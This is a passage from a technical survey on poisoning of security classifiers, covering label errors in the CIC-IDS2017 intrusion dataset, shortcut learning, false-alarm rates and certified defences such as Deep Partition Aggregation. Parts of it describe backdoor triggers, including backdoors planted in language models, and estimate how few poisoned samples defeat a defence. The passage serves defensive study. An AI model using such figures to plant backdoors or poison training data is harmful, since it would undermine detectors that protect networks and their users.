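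Yang and colleagues recommend that dataset builders record where each file came from, run files with disputed labels in an isolated environment, and limit the number or weight of near-identical files. Running the files would have revealed that many of the ransomware variants McAfee reported did not work. It could also show that an altered harmless app still behaves harmlessly, but running a file takes much longer than scanning it.

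A limit on near-copies would have to be strict. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 56% of misclassification attempts succeeded with only five copies per target, and five were enough against most of Lan and colleagues' detectors at the looser setting. But criminals release many near-identical versions of their malware, so a strict limit would discard genuine examples too. For a new or rare family, those versions may be the only examples a developer has.

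## Intrusion detectors and attacks seen only a few times

An intrusion detector monitors a network's traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Many researchers train such detectors on CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of simulated traffic. Some malware collections leave out small families, but CIC-IDS2017 includes several very rare attacks, one with only 11 examples.

### Eleven examples from one afternoon

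To make the *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity simulated the ordinary traffic of 25 users and attacked its own test network over five days in July 2017. A program called CICFlowMeter then turned the recorded traffic into flows. A flow summarises the packets that two computers exchange in one connection, using about 80 measurements such as the connection's duration and the size of its largest packet.

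*Domain Knowledge Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2019) counts 2,830,743 flows in the dataset, of which 2,273,097 are benign and 557,646 malicious. Malicious flows therefore make up 19.7% of the total. The paper gives their share as 24.5%, which is actually the ratio of malicious to benign flows. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, rebuilt the flows from the recorded traffic and got nearly the same total. Only 11 flows belong to the Heartbleed attack, about one in 257,000.

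Heartbleed exploits a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The attacker sends a short message but overstates its length, and a vulnerable server replies with the stated number of bytes, taking the extra ones from its own memory. According to the institute's timetable, one computer attacked one server between 15:12 and 15:32 on 5 July. The 11 flows are therefore more like pieces of one attack than separate attacks.

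### Labels assigned by address and time

The dataset's creators labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacking computer and its victim during a certain period. They did not check whether the flow contained an attack.

CICFlowMeter also split many connections in two. It ended a flow at the first FIN packet, even though a FIN only means that one side has finished sending. The last few packets then became a second flow with the same label. Engelen and colleagues found that these extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of several attack classes.

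Many other flows labelled as attacks came from failed or empty connections. After repairing the split connections, Engelen and colleagues had 679 flows labelled as cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in web pages. Only 27 of them carried any data from the attacker, so misleading labels outnumbered genuine ones by 24 to one, although nobody had tried to poison the data.

In total, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the dataset. They then trained a random forest on three quarters of each version and tested it on the rest:

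| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | Share caught, original | Share caught, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 99% | 97% |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 45% | 99% |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 11% | 67% |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 70% | 83% |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 7% | 0% |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 67% | 89% |

Overall accuracy was 99% on both versions, so it did not reflect these changes. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic partly by packets that reset a connection. It was detecting failed connections, which made up most of the botnet class.

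Relabelling could not fix the largest attack class, which had 230,124 flows. The tool that generated them should have kept the victim's connections open but instead signalled the server to close them, so the attack didn't work.

The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists further errors, such as duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps, and describes two repaired versions of the dataset. Even papers that use the original version are hard to compare. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers had merged, reduced or dropped different classes, and that no two of the papers it examined had the same class counts.

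### What three test examples can prove

If developers hold out a quarter of the data for testing, they have about three Heartbleed flows to test on. Suppose the detector catches all three. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

A detector that misses 63% of Heartbleed attacks would therefore get a perfect score in one test out of twenty. Catching 11 out of 11 would lower the upper bound on the miss rate only to 24%, and getting it below 1% would take 299 catches in a row. Bad results are uncertain too. On the corrected data, the forest missed all three SQL injection flows in the test set, but its true detection rate for such attacks could still be as high as 63%.

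This calculation assumes that the test flows are independent examples of the attacks the detector will face, but flows from one 20-minute session are not independent. If the whole session counts as a single example, the upper bound on the miss rate is 95% even when the detector gets a perfect score.

Large classes can also contain less evidence than their counts suggest. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) removed duplicate flows, and flows whose measurements appeared under more than one label, from a corrected version of the dataset. This left 7,695 port scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version.

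### A perfect score, then none of 1,000

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) checked what such detectors had learned. They built Trustee, a tool that approximates a trained model with a decision tree small enough for a person to read.

A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 caught every Heartbleed flow in the test set. Based on a decision tree used to explain the forest, it apparently recognised these flows by the size of the server's largest packet. This is a sensible clue, since the attack makes the server send back a lot of data. But the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed flows almost as well, because the connection in the recorded attack had stayed open between messages, which made this time unusually long.

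The researchers then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same attack tool, but closed each connection after the server leaked its data. The packets were about as large as before, but the times were much shorter. The forest missed all 1,000 flows. This 100% miss rate is far above the 63% bound, which covers only attacks drawn from the same source as the test examples.

Jacobs and colleagues also examined nPrintML, a system that uses every bit of a packet's header as a separate feature. Its F1 score on CIC-IDS2017 was 0.999 out of 1. Using Trustee, they found that it relied heavily on a header field called time to live, a counter that each router lowers by one. The attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so their counters differed. Windows and Linux also start the counter at different values, so the system could use it to identify an attack launched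 from Windows computers.

The researchers deleted this shortcut field, retrained the model, and repeated the process with other important fields until only one optional part of the header was left. The model still scored 0.990, because traffic from a single test network contains many accidental differences between attacks and normal use.

They then tried the original nPrintML model on traffic from a university campus, where its average F1 score was 0.28. It detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of the 1,366 port scans. Some of the labels may be wrong because they came from Suricata, a detector that uses hand-written rules, but such errors probably don't explain such a large drop. Jacobs and colleagues caution that they could test only the few published models that others can reproduce, so their cases may not be representative.

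Shortcuts can matter most for quiet attacks. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested detectors for internet-connected devices. Nonlinear models caught more than 99.8% of high-volume and other active attacks from traffic behaviour alone. The detectors caught only 27.78% of DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through internet address lookups, and none of it after the researchers removed contextual features.

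### Giving rare attacks more weight

Developers often compensate for a rare class by making each of its examples count more in the loss. For a group of flows that the detector cannot tell apart, with k labelled "attack" and m labelled "benign", a weight of w on the attack class changes the predicted probability of an attack to

p = wk/(wk + m)

Suppose the training set contains 10 genuine examples of an attack, and a poisoner adds 10 identical flows labelled "benign". Without weighting, p is 0.5, but giving each attack example a weight of 100 raises it to 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. The poisoner would then need 1,000 false labels to bring it back to 0.5.

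The same weight also multiplies the effect of false attack labels. Suppose a backup program has produced 1,000 correctly labelled harmless flows, and someone adds 10 more falsely labelled as attacks. The predicted probability of an attack is about 1% without weighting and 50% with a weight of 100. Weighting therefore makes it harder for a poisoner to hide an attack, but it also means that causing false alarms takes only a hundredth as many poisoned samples. False alarms were the aim of the simulated attack on TikTok in the previous section.

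Weighting adds no evidence. In the example with 10 labels of each kind, a prediction of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of such flows are attacks. For groups like this, a weight of 100 with an alarm threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as no weighting with a threshold of 1/101. In a real neural network, weighting can also change which features the model learns, so the two methods are only roughly equivalent.

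Giving Heartbleed the same total influence as the benign class in CIC-IDS2017 would require a weight of about 207,000 on each of its 11 flows. A single harmless flow falsely labelled "Heartbleed" would get that weight too. Jacobs and colleagues similarly balanced their training data by repeating the rare flows, but their forest still missed all 1,000 new attacks, because copies of one session don't show how the attack looks in another.

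### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have very low error rates and still produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this with Bayes' rule. Let r be the base rate of attacks, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the share of harmless connections it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

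rd/(rd + (1 − r)f)

Suppose one connection in 100,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless connections. For every 100,000 connections, it raises on average about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would hardly change that share. To make half the alarms real, developers would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

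Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, 66% are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches only 70% of them.

He knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. But research on operators of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most people would already have stopped trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

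Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain a far larger share of attacks than real networks do. In CIC-IDS2017, 19.7% of flows are malicious. On that dataset, the detector in the first example would appear to be right in 99.6% of its alarms, compared with 1% on the real network.

### New attacks and changing networks

The counting formula gives no answer for a kind of attack that never appeared in training, because k and m are both zero. The detector has to classify such an attack by its similarity to the training examples.

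Zaro measured how well this works. Four detectors trained on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, with their thresholds set to flag about 1% of harmless flows. Zaro then repeatedly retrained them without one of six attack families and tested them on the missing family:

| Detector | Known attacks caught | Attacks from unseen families caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 76.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 100% | 40.2% |
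| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer neural network | 99.9% | 22.8% |

The detectors were much better at resisting evasion. When Zaro altered known attacks in ways a real attacker plausibly could, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of them. An altered attack usually stays close to the original, whereas a new attack may look more like harmless traffic. Some researchers use altered attacks in place of new ones, and Zaro had planned to do so before seeing these results.

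Zaro cites less discouraging results from Sarhan and colleagues, in which detectors caught most unseen classes of attack but failed on some whose features differed a lot from those of the training attacks. Coupling would produce this pattern, because the labels of older attacks help a detector recognize a new one only if the detector represents the old and new attacks similarly.

Harmless traffic also changes. In another test, Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. Their false positive rates rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, that would mean 4,000 to 6,000 more false alarms daily. The convolutional network detected 96.2% of known attacks, down from 99.9%. The traffic came from one week on one test network. Over months, a real network gains new devices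 and software, so its traffic would probably change more.

### Common faults in security research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults and found at least three in every paper.

CIC-IDS2017 has several of these faults, such as unrepresentative data, inaccurate labels, and features that distinguish attacks only by accident. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the full list, which also includes ignoring the base rate, testing only in a laboratory, and making inappropriate assumptions about the attacker. Another fault is leaving simple methods out of a comparison, since a complicated neural network may be no better than a decision tree.

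Data snooping, in which a model benefits from information its developers would not have in practice, is harder to notice. For example, researchers may choose features after looking at the test set, or train on later data and test on earlier data. A random split of network traffic can have a similar effect because it puts flows from the same attack session in both the training and test sets. Zaro used such a split for the main experiment and describes the near-perfect scores on known attacks as a ceiling, not an estimate of performance in the field.

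Snooping also includes cleaning the data in ways that would be impossible in practice. Arp and colleagues warn against removing examples with uncertain labels from the test set. Zaro's removal of flows with conflicting labels comes close to this. Zaro is right that no detector could classify those flows correctly under every label they carried, but a detector in use would still have to classify them.

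Researchers make a related error if they choose the alarm threshold using the test set, because the reported false positive rate may then not hold on a real network. Arp and colleagues recommend setting it on separate validation data, as Zaro did. But the rise in false alarms on later traffic shows that even a properly chosen threshold needs regular checks.

### Models pretrained on network traffic

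Some newer models train first on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, for instance by predicting hidden parts of packets, and then on a smaller labelled set. This could help with rare attacks, because the model would already have learned useful features and need fewer labelled examples. Recent tests have found serious weaknesses in these models, though many of the tests had them classify types of traffic rather than detect attacks.

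*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine models from eight reproducible papers, all with F1 scores close to 1. Two of the models, ET-BERT and YaTC, were pretrained. The researchers concluded that none of the nine could be trusted to work outside the setting where it was trained, and they traced every failure to the training data. The article is an editorial that was not peer reviewed, and they chose the papers through an informal search. Several of the researchers also worked on Trustee, so the review does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

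*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal representations of four pretrained models, including ET-BERT and YaTC. The representations of different flows had an average similarity of 0.86, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A classifier that relies on such similar representations may struggle to tell the flows apart. Correcting this raised F1 scores by up to 0.35 without changing the models' architecture. The models also responded to the contents of packets, which real networks often encrypt.

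Developers try to prevent shortcuts by deleting header fields before training. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) reports that ET-BERT omits the headers that contain network addresses, and that some other models also remove or randomise sequence numbers and timestamps. This only helps with fields the developers already suspect. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) cites research showing that pretrained models can also exploit correlations created when researchers build a dataset and split it into training and test sets.

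### Combining detectors with rules and analysts

A rule can detect an attack without any training examples, but someone has to understand the attack before they can write the rule. For Heartbleed, the rule could compare the size a message claims with its actual size. It should also catch the 1,000 attacks that the random forest missed, since closing the connection early doesn't change either size.

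Learned detectors may therefore be most useful against attacks that no rule covers yet. The best evidence here is that Zaro's random forest caught an average of 76.2% of the flows from attack families it had never seen. One attack can produce many flows, so catching some of them may be enough to alert an analyst. However, the result was measured on a test network with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless flows, which would produce far too many alarms for people to check by hand.

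A second check can remove most of the false alarms. In the earlier example, the detector raised about 101 alarms on 100,000 connections, and one of them was real. If a rule or an analyst then keeps 99% of real alarms and only 1% of false ones, about one real alarm and one false alarm remain on average. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, because a rule based on the same misleading header field would repeat the detector's mistakes.

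Automatic rules would have to do much of this work on a busy network. With a million connections a day, the detector would raise about 1,010 alarms, which would take an analyst 84 hours to check at five minutes each.

Researchers suggested combining learned detection with signatures as early as 1988, according to Axelsson. But neither Axelsson nor Zaro measured how well learned detectors, rules and analysts work together in practice. Microsoft reported that one of its monotonic models caught malware that nothing else caught. This is closer to field evidence and supports using several kinds of detection together, but it is a vendor's own claim and does not measure what analysts contributed.

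Axelsson warned that an attacker might teach a detector to accept malicious activity as normal. Analysts' decisions can also become training labels, and an analyst who has to dismiss a hundred false alarms for every real one may occasionally dismiss a real attack. If the detector later trains on those decisions, 11 such mistakes would be enough to cancel out 11 correctly labeled examples of a rare attack.

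## How many poisoned samples a defence can tolerate

Most of the filters in the earlier experiments were designed to find and remove poisoned samples, but they often missed those that looked ordinary. Another kind of defence leaves the poisoned samples in the training set but limits the effect of each one, so that developers can calculate how many can be present without changing a prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a simple defence of this kind, called Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA).

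### One sample, one vote

DPA splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every new input. An added sample lands in one part, so it can change only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading category to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The number of added samples that a prediction is sure to survive is therefore

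tolerance = (votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up)/2

rounded down. If 250 models vote 180 to 70, the lead is 110 and the prediction survives 55 added samples (54 if the rule for ties favours the runner-up). Removing a genuine sample also counts as one change. Altering a sample counts as two, because it removes the old version and adds a new one.

Levine and Feizi assign each sample to a part based on the sample's own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. If they dealt the samples out in order, one extra sample near the start would push all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. They also fix the random choices in training, so that the same part always produces the same model.

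The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the poisoned samples. A developer, who has only the training set that may be poisoned, would use it in reverse, to infer what a clean set would have produced. If the developer's models vote 180 to 70 and at most 55 of the training samples are false additions, a clean set would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

### What the guarantee costs

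Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many added or removed samples the classifier could tolerate while still guaranteeing a correct answer on half of the test images:

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
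| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a model trained on 20 of them is right about half the time, and 3,000 such models together are right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is much harder. Nine samples are only 0.018% of its training set, yet accuracy fell to 70% with this guarantee, compared with 85.75% for a different network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Splitting the training set into more parts gave worse results, because models trained on 200 images each disagreed so much that the leads shrank.

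In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on a version of ImageNet with small pictures and 1,000 classes, and the loss of accuracy was larger still. A single network was right 52.5% of the time, a vote of three models 35.9% and a vote of sixteen 18.3%. With sixteen votes, DPA can never guarantee that a prediction will withstand more than eight changes to the training data. The researchers cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9 by using smaller networks for the smaller parts of the data, but classifying the test images took roughly six to eight times as long.

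DPA resisted more poisoned samples in practice than it guarantees. Wang and Feizi put a black patch on 32 training images as a backdoor trigger and gave them all the same false label. The single network then assigned 70% of patched test images to the attacker's class, while the vote of sixteen models did so for 23%. Each model had trained on only about two of the patched images. Each part had about the same poisoning rate as the whole set, so the protection came from the smaller number of poisoned images, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number matters more than the rate. With 384 patched images, or about 24 per model, the vote did hardly better than the single network (97% against 98%).

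### Later versions

Two extensions of the same idea give larger guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains the models on overlapping sets of samples, so each sample is used in several models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round, in which every model votes for one of the two categories that got the most votes in the first.

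Recent work has questioned whether DPA needs so many parts. DPA assumes that one false sample is enough to change a model's vote, although it may take many. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. DPA can guarantee the result against at most three false samples, because changing four votes would reverse it. But if an attacker must change 20 labels to switch any one model, reversing the result takes 80 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label changes each model can withstand and combines the results. On CIFAR-10, a vote with ten parts then tolerated a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. In several of the paper's tests, a single model trained on all the data had better guarantees than the vote.

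Levine and Feizi had already reported 392 changed labels for the median image on CIFAR-10, so this median is not a new record. They used a different type of model, split the training data into 1,000 parts and applied a slightly stricter measure. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues guaranteed some predictions against up to 1,000 changed labels, which a vote of 1,000 models cannot do under DPA's rule. Their exact calculation holds only for infinitely wide networks and for attackers who change labels without adding samples.

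*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates its guarantees for handwritten digits in a few seconds, while DPA took about 20 hours to train 3,000 models. However, DPA's guarantees were stronger in every test. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves the guarantees derived from differential privacy. It is still uncertain how much poison a vote can actually withstand. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that an attack designed for a single network mostly failed against a vote of 800 networks, but it names attacks designed for such votes as an open problem.

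### Rare classes get less protection

Suppose a class has 100 examples and the developer splits the training set into 250 parts. The chance that a given part contains none of the 100 is

(1 − 1/250)^100 = 0.67

About 167 of the 250 models therefore have no examples of the class in their training data and will almost never vote for it, which leaves about 83 that might. A class with 5,000 examples averages 20 per part, so the chance that a given part has none is about two in a billion.

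The result depends on the votes of the 167 models that have never seen the rare class. If they spread their votes evenly over nine other classes, the rare class can still win by 83 votes to about 19, with a tolerance of 32 changes. But a malware detector may have only two categories. If the rare group is a malware family and the 167 models call its files harmless, "harmless" wins by 167 to 83. The detector then misses the family without any poisoning, and DPA guarantees that up to 42 changes would not alter this wrong answer.

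A similar effect appears in a real dataset of traffic signs. The dataset has 43 classes, so each model saw about 18 images per class when the data was split into 50 parts and about nine when it was split into 100. Accuracy fell from 89% with 50 parts to 56% with 100.

Using fewer parts gives each model more examples of the rare class but leaves fewer votes. With ten parts, each model would train on about ten of the 100 examples, but ten votes can guarantee a prediction against at most five changes to the training data. A run-off would probably not help much, because a model trained without any examples of the class would also vote against it in the second round.

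### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that no defence can do much to avoid this trade-off. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to predict an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N. The conjecture does not specify the constant.

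For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner predicts the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. Under the conjecture, for any learner and a training set of any size N, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the prediction no better than a random guess by adding and removing, on average, at most on the order of N/n samples.

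If N/n of the N samples are poisoned, a random selection of n samples contains one poisoned sample on average, so a selection large enough to learn from is unlikely to be clean.

If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer can split the N samples into N/n parts of n samples each. If the leading category wins by a fixed share of the votes, the defence tolerates that share of N/(2n) poisoned samples. For N = 50,000 and n = 200, there are 250 parts, and a lead of 44% gives a tolerance of 55, as in the first example.

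Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three artificial problems:

- **Matching labels to groups.** The inputs fall into k perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes the order of k samples, and poisoning the order of 1/k of the training set defeats any defence.
- **Pure memorisation.** There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels. Learning one label takes the order of m samples, because the input has to turn up in the training set. It appears there about N/m times, so the attacker only has to tamper with about that many examples.
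- **Round clouds of points.** Each class is a bell-shaped cloud around an unknown centre, and all clouds have the same spread. An input that lies almost equally far from the two nearest centres takes more samples to learn and fewer to poison.

The proofs cover only learners whose predictions depend on the training labels. In the first problem, for example, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set must swap the predictions. In the second, swapping them on every copy of one input must swap the predictions for that input. Both conditions exclude a program that always answers "cat", because poisoned samples could not change its predictions.

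For neural networks trained on photographs, text or program files, the claim remains a conjecture, though a related theorem supports it. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) considers two-category problems in which one of the available rules is always right, and proves that the lowest achievable error is proportional to the poisoning rate times the VC dimension. The number of clean samples needed for learning scales similarly with the VC dimension. The paper also shows that when no available rule is always right, learners without randomness cannot achieve the usual kind of guarantee. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves limits for randomised learners too.

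The conjecture concerns attacks on a chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the power of attacks meant to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy.

### An illustration for rare classes

Because the conjecture is about single inputs, it suggests a rule of thumb for a rare class, though nobody has proved this for real classifiers. Suppose the class has N_c genuine examples in a training set of N, and a learner needs s of them. If examples of other classes don't help, a random selection has to contain about n = sN/N_c samples to include s from the class. Then

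N/n = N_c/s

The size of the whole training set cancels out, as it did in the counting formula. With s = 10, a class of 100 examples tolerates on the order of 10 poisoned samples, and a class of 5,000 tolerates on the order of 500. Adding examples of other classes would change neither number. With s = 1, a class tolerates on the order of N_c poisoned samples, which agrees with Jagielski and colleagues' proof that one false label per genuine example forces a tie.

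These numbers are rough upper limits. "The order of 10" could mean 5 or 30, and a real attacker usually knows less than the conjecture assumes. If a malware family shares code with a common one, a detector may need only a few examples of the family itself, which would make s small and the tolerance higher.

Ordinary training may also tolerate far fewer poisoned samples than the limit allows. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, adding clean text did not raise the number of documents a backdoor needed. With DPA, a developer could split extra data into more parts of the same size, so the tolerance would grow with the training set. But each model would still learn from only one small part, which is hardly practical for a language model that needs billions of tokens.

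### Adding genuine examples

According to the formula, increasing N_c or reducing s should protect a rare class. Going from 100 genuine examples to 200 would raise the tolerance from about 10 poisoned samples to about 20. The closest measurement comes from Shan and colleagues' image generators, where the number of poisoned samples needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images of the concept.

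Developers have to verify the new examples, because an attacker can also supply files through the channels they usually collect from. Assuming an analyst needs half an hour per file, verifying 100 more files for each of 200 malware families would take 10,000 hours. A new family may not have another 100 files to collect.

### Pretraining

For a class of 100 examples, reducing s from 10 to 2 would raise the number of poisoned samples a defence can tolerate from about 10 to about 50, without adding any examples. Pretraining can reduce s by teaching a model useful features before it sees the labels.

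Levine and Feizi tried this in a second version of DPA, which learns features from all the images without their labels and then divides up only the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, the accuracy of the vote rose from 56% to 90%, and the median tolerance from 5 changes to 124. The two tolerances are not directly comparable, because the 124 changes are all to labels. The second version assumes that every image is genuine, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who adds images.

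Without pretraining, Wang and colleagues reduced s by also training each model on automatically varied copies of its images. This roughly doubled DPA's tolerance on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy. It required more computation but no additional data, and the guarantee still covered added samples.

With a large pretrained model, a defence can tolerate some poisoned samples even when each class has only ten examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that can compare a picture with the written name of a class. For each of five classes, the classifier measures the distance from a new picture to each of the ten examples, discards the four largest and four smallest distances, and averages the remaining two. It then combines this average with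 the distance to the class name. The average stays within the range of the genuine distances when up to four of a class's examples are poisoned, but five poisoned examples can push it outside that range.

With three poisoned examples, the classifier guaranteed a correct answer for 92% of test pictures from a version of ImageNet, compared with 66% for DPA and 70% for a similar method that ignores the class names. These percentages are imprecise because the test had only 50 pictures. With five poisoned examples, none of the three methods guaranteed a correct answer for any picture. The class name helps because it is evidence that the attacker cannot change by poisoning the examples.

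Lai and colleagues assume that the attacker has not touched CLIP's own training data. Developers who use a pretrained model don't have to train it themselves, but they depend on data they didn't choose, which may contain a backdoor like those in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Pretraining may also help less with network traffic, given the weaknesses Beltiukov and colleagues found in pretrained traffic models.

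### Records of where data came from

Records of where each sample came from would let a developer measure a defence's tolerance in attackers instead of samples. If DPA put everything from one account into the same part, that account could change only one vote, whether it submitted five files or 5,000. Wang and Feizi mention a related method, Temporal Aggregation, which splits data by when it was collected and protects against attacks that are too short or start too late.

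Recording the source of each new file should take little work, but older collections may lack this information. The records also help less against an attacker with many identities, such as the webmail spammers. Splitting by source can also harm rare classes. For example, the 11 Heartbleed flows from a single attack session would all go into one part and give the attack only one vote. None of the experiments with DPA measured how much protection such records add.

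### A trusted test for each rare class

A separate test can reveal the damage from poisoning before a classifier goes into use, although it cannot prevent the poisoning. Even a small test can catch a serious failure. If poisoning makes a detector miss half of a malware family, the chance that it still catches all ten independent test files from that family is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If it misses only a fifth of the family, the chance is 11%, so smaller failures need larger tests.

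The test files have to come from a trusted source and stay out of the training set. Holding back ten of 100 genuine examples would lower the tolerance in the illustration from about 10 poisoned samples to 9. Verifying ten files for each of 200 families, at half an hour per file, would take 1,000 hours, a tenth of the time needed to add 100 training files per family.

A developer who knew which group to test would almost certainly have detected the damage from Jagielski and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 attacks by testing the classifier on ten trusted images from one of the worst-hit groups. The same kind of test would probably miss a backdoor if the samples lacked its trigger, or an attack on a single file like those in Yang and colleagues' malware experiments.

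A failed test also doesn't identify the poisoned samples. If the developer recorded where each sample came from, they could retrain the classifier repeatedly, leaving out a different source each time, and see when the errors disappear. This takes 20 training runs for 20 sources, and it may not work if the attacker used several sources.
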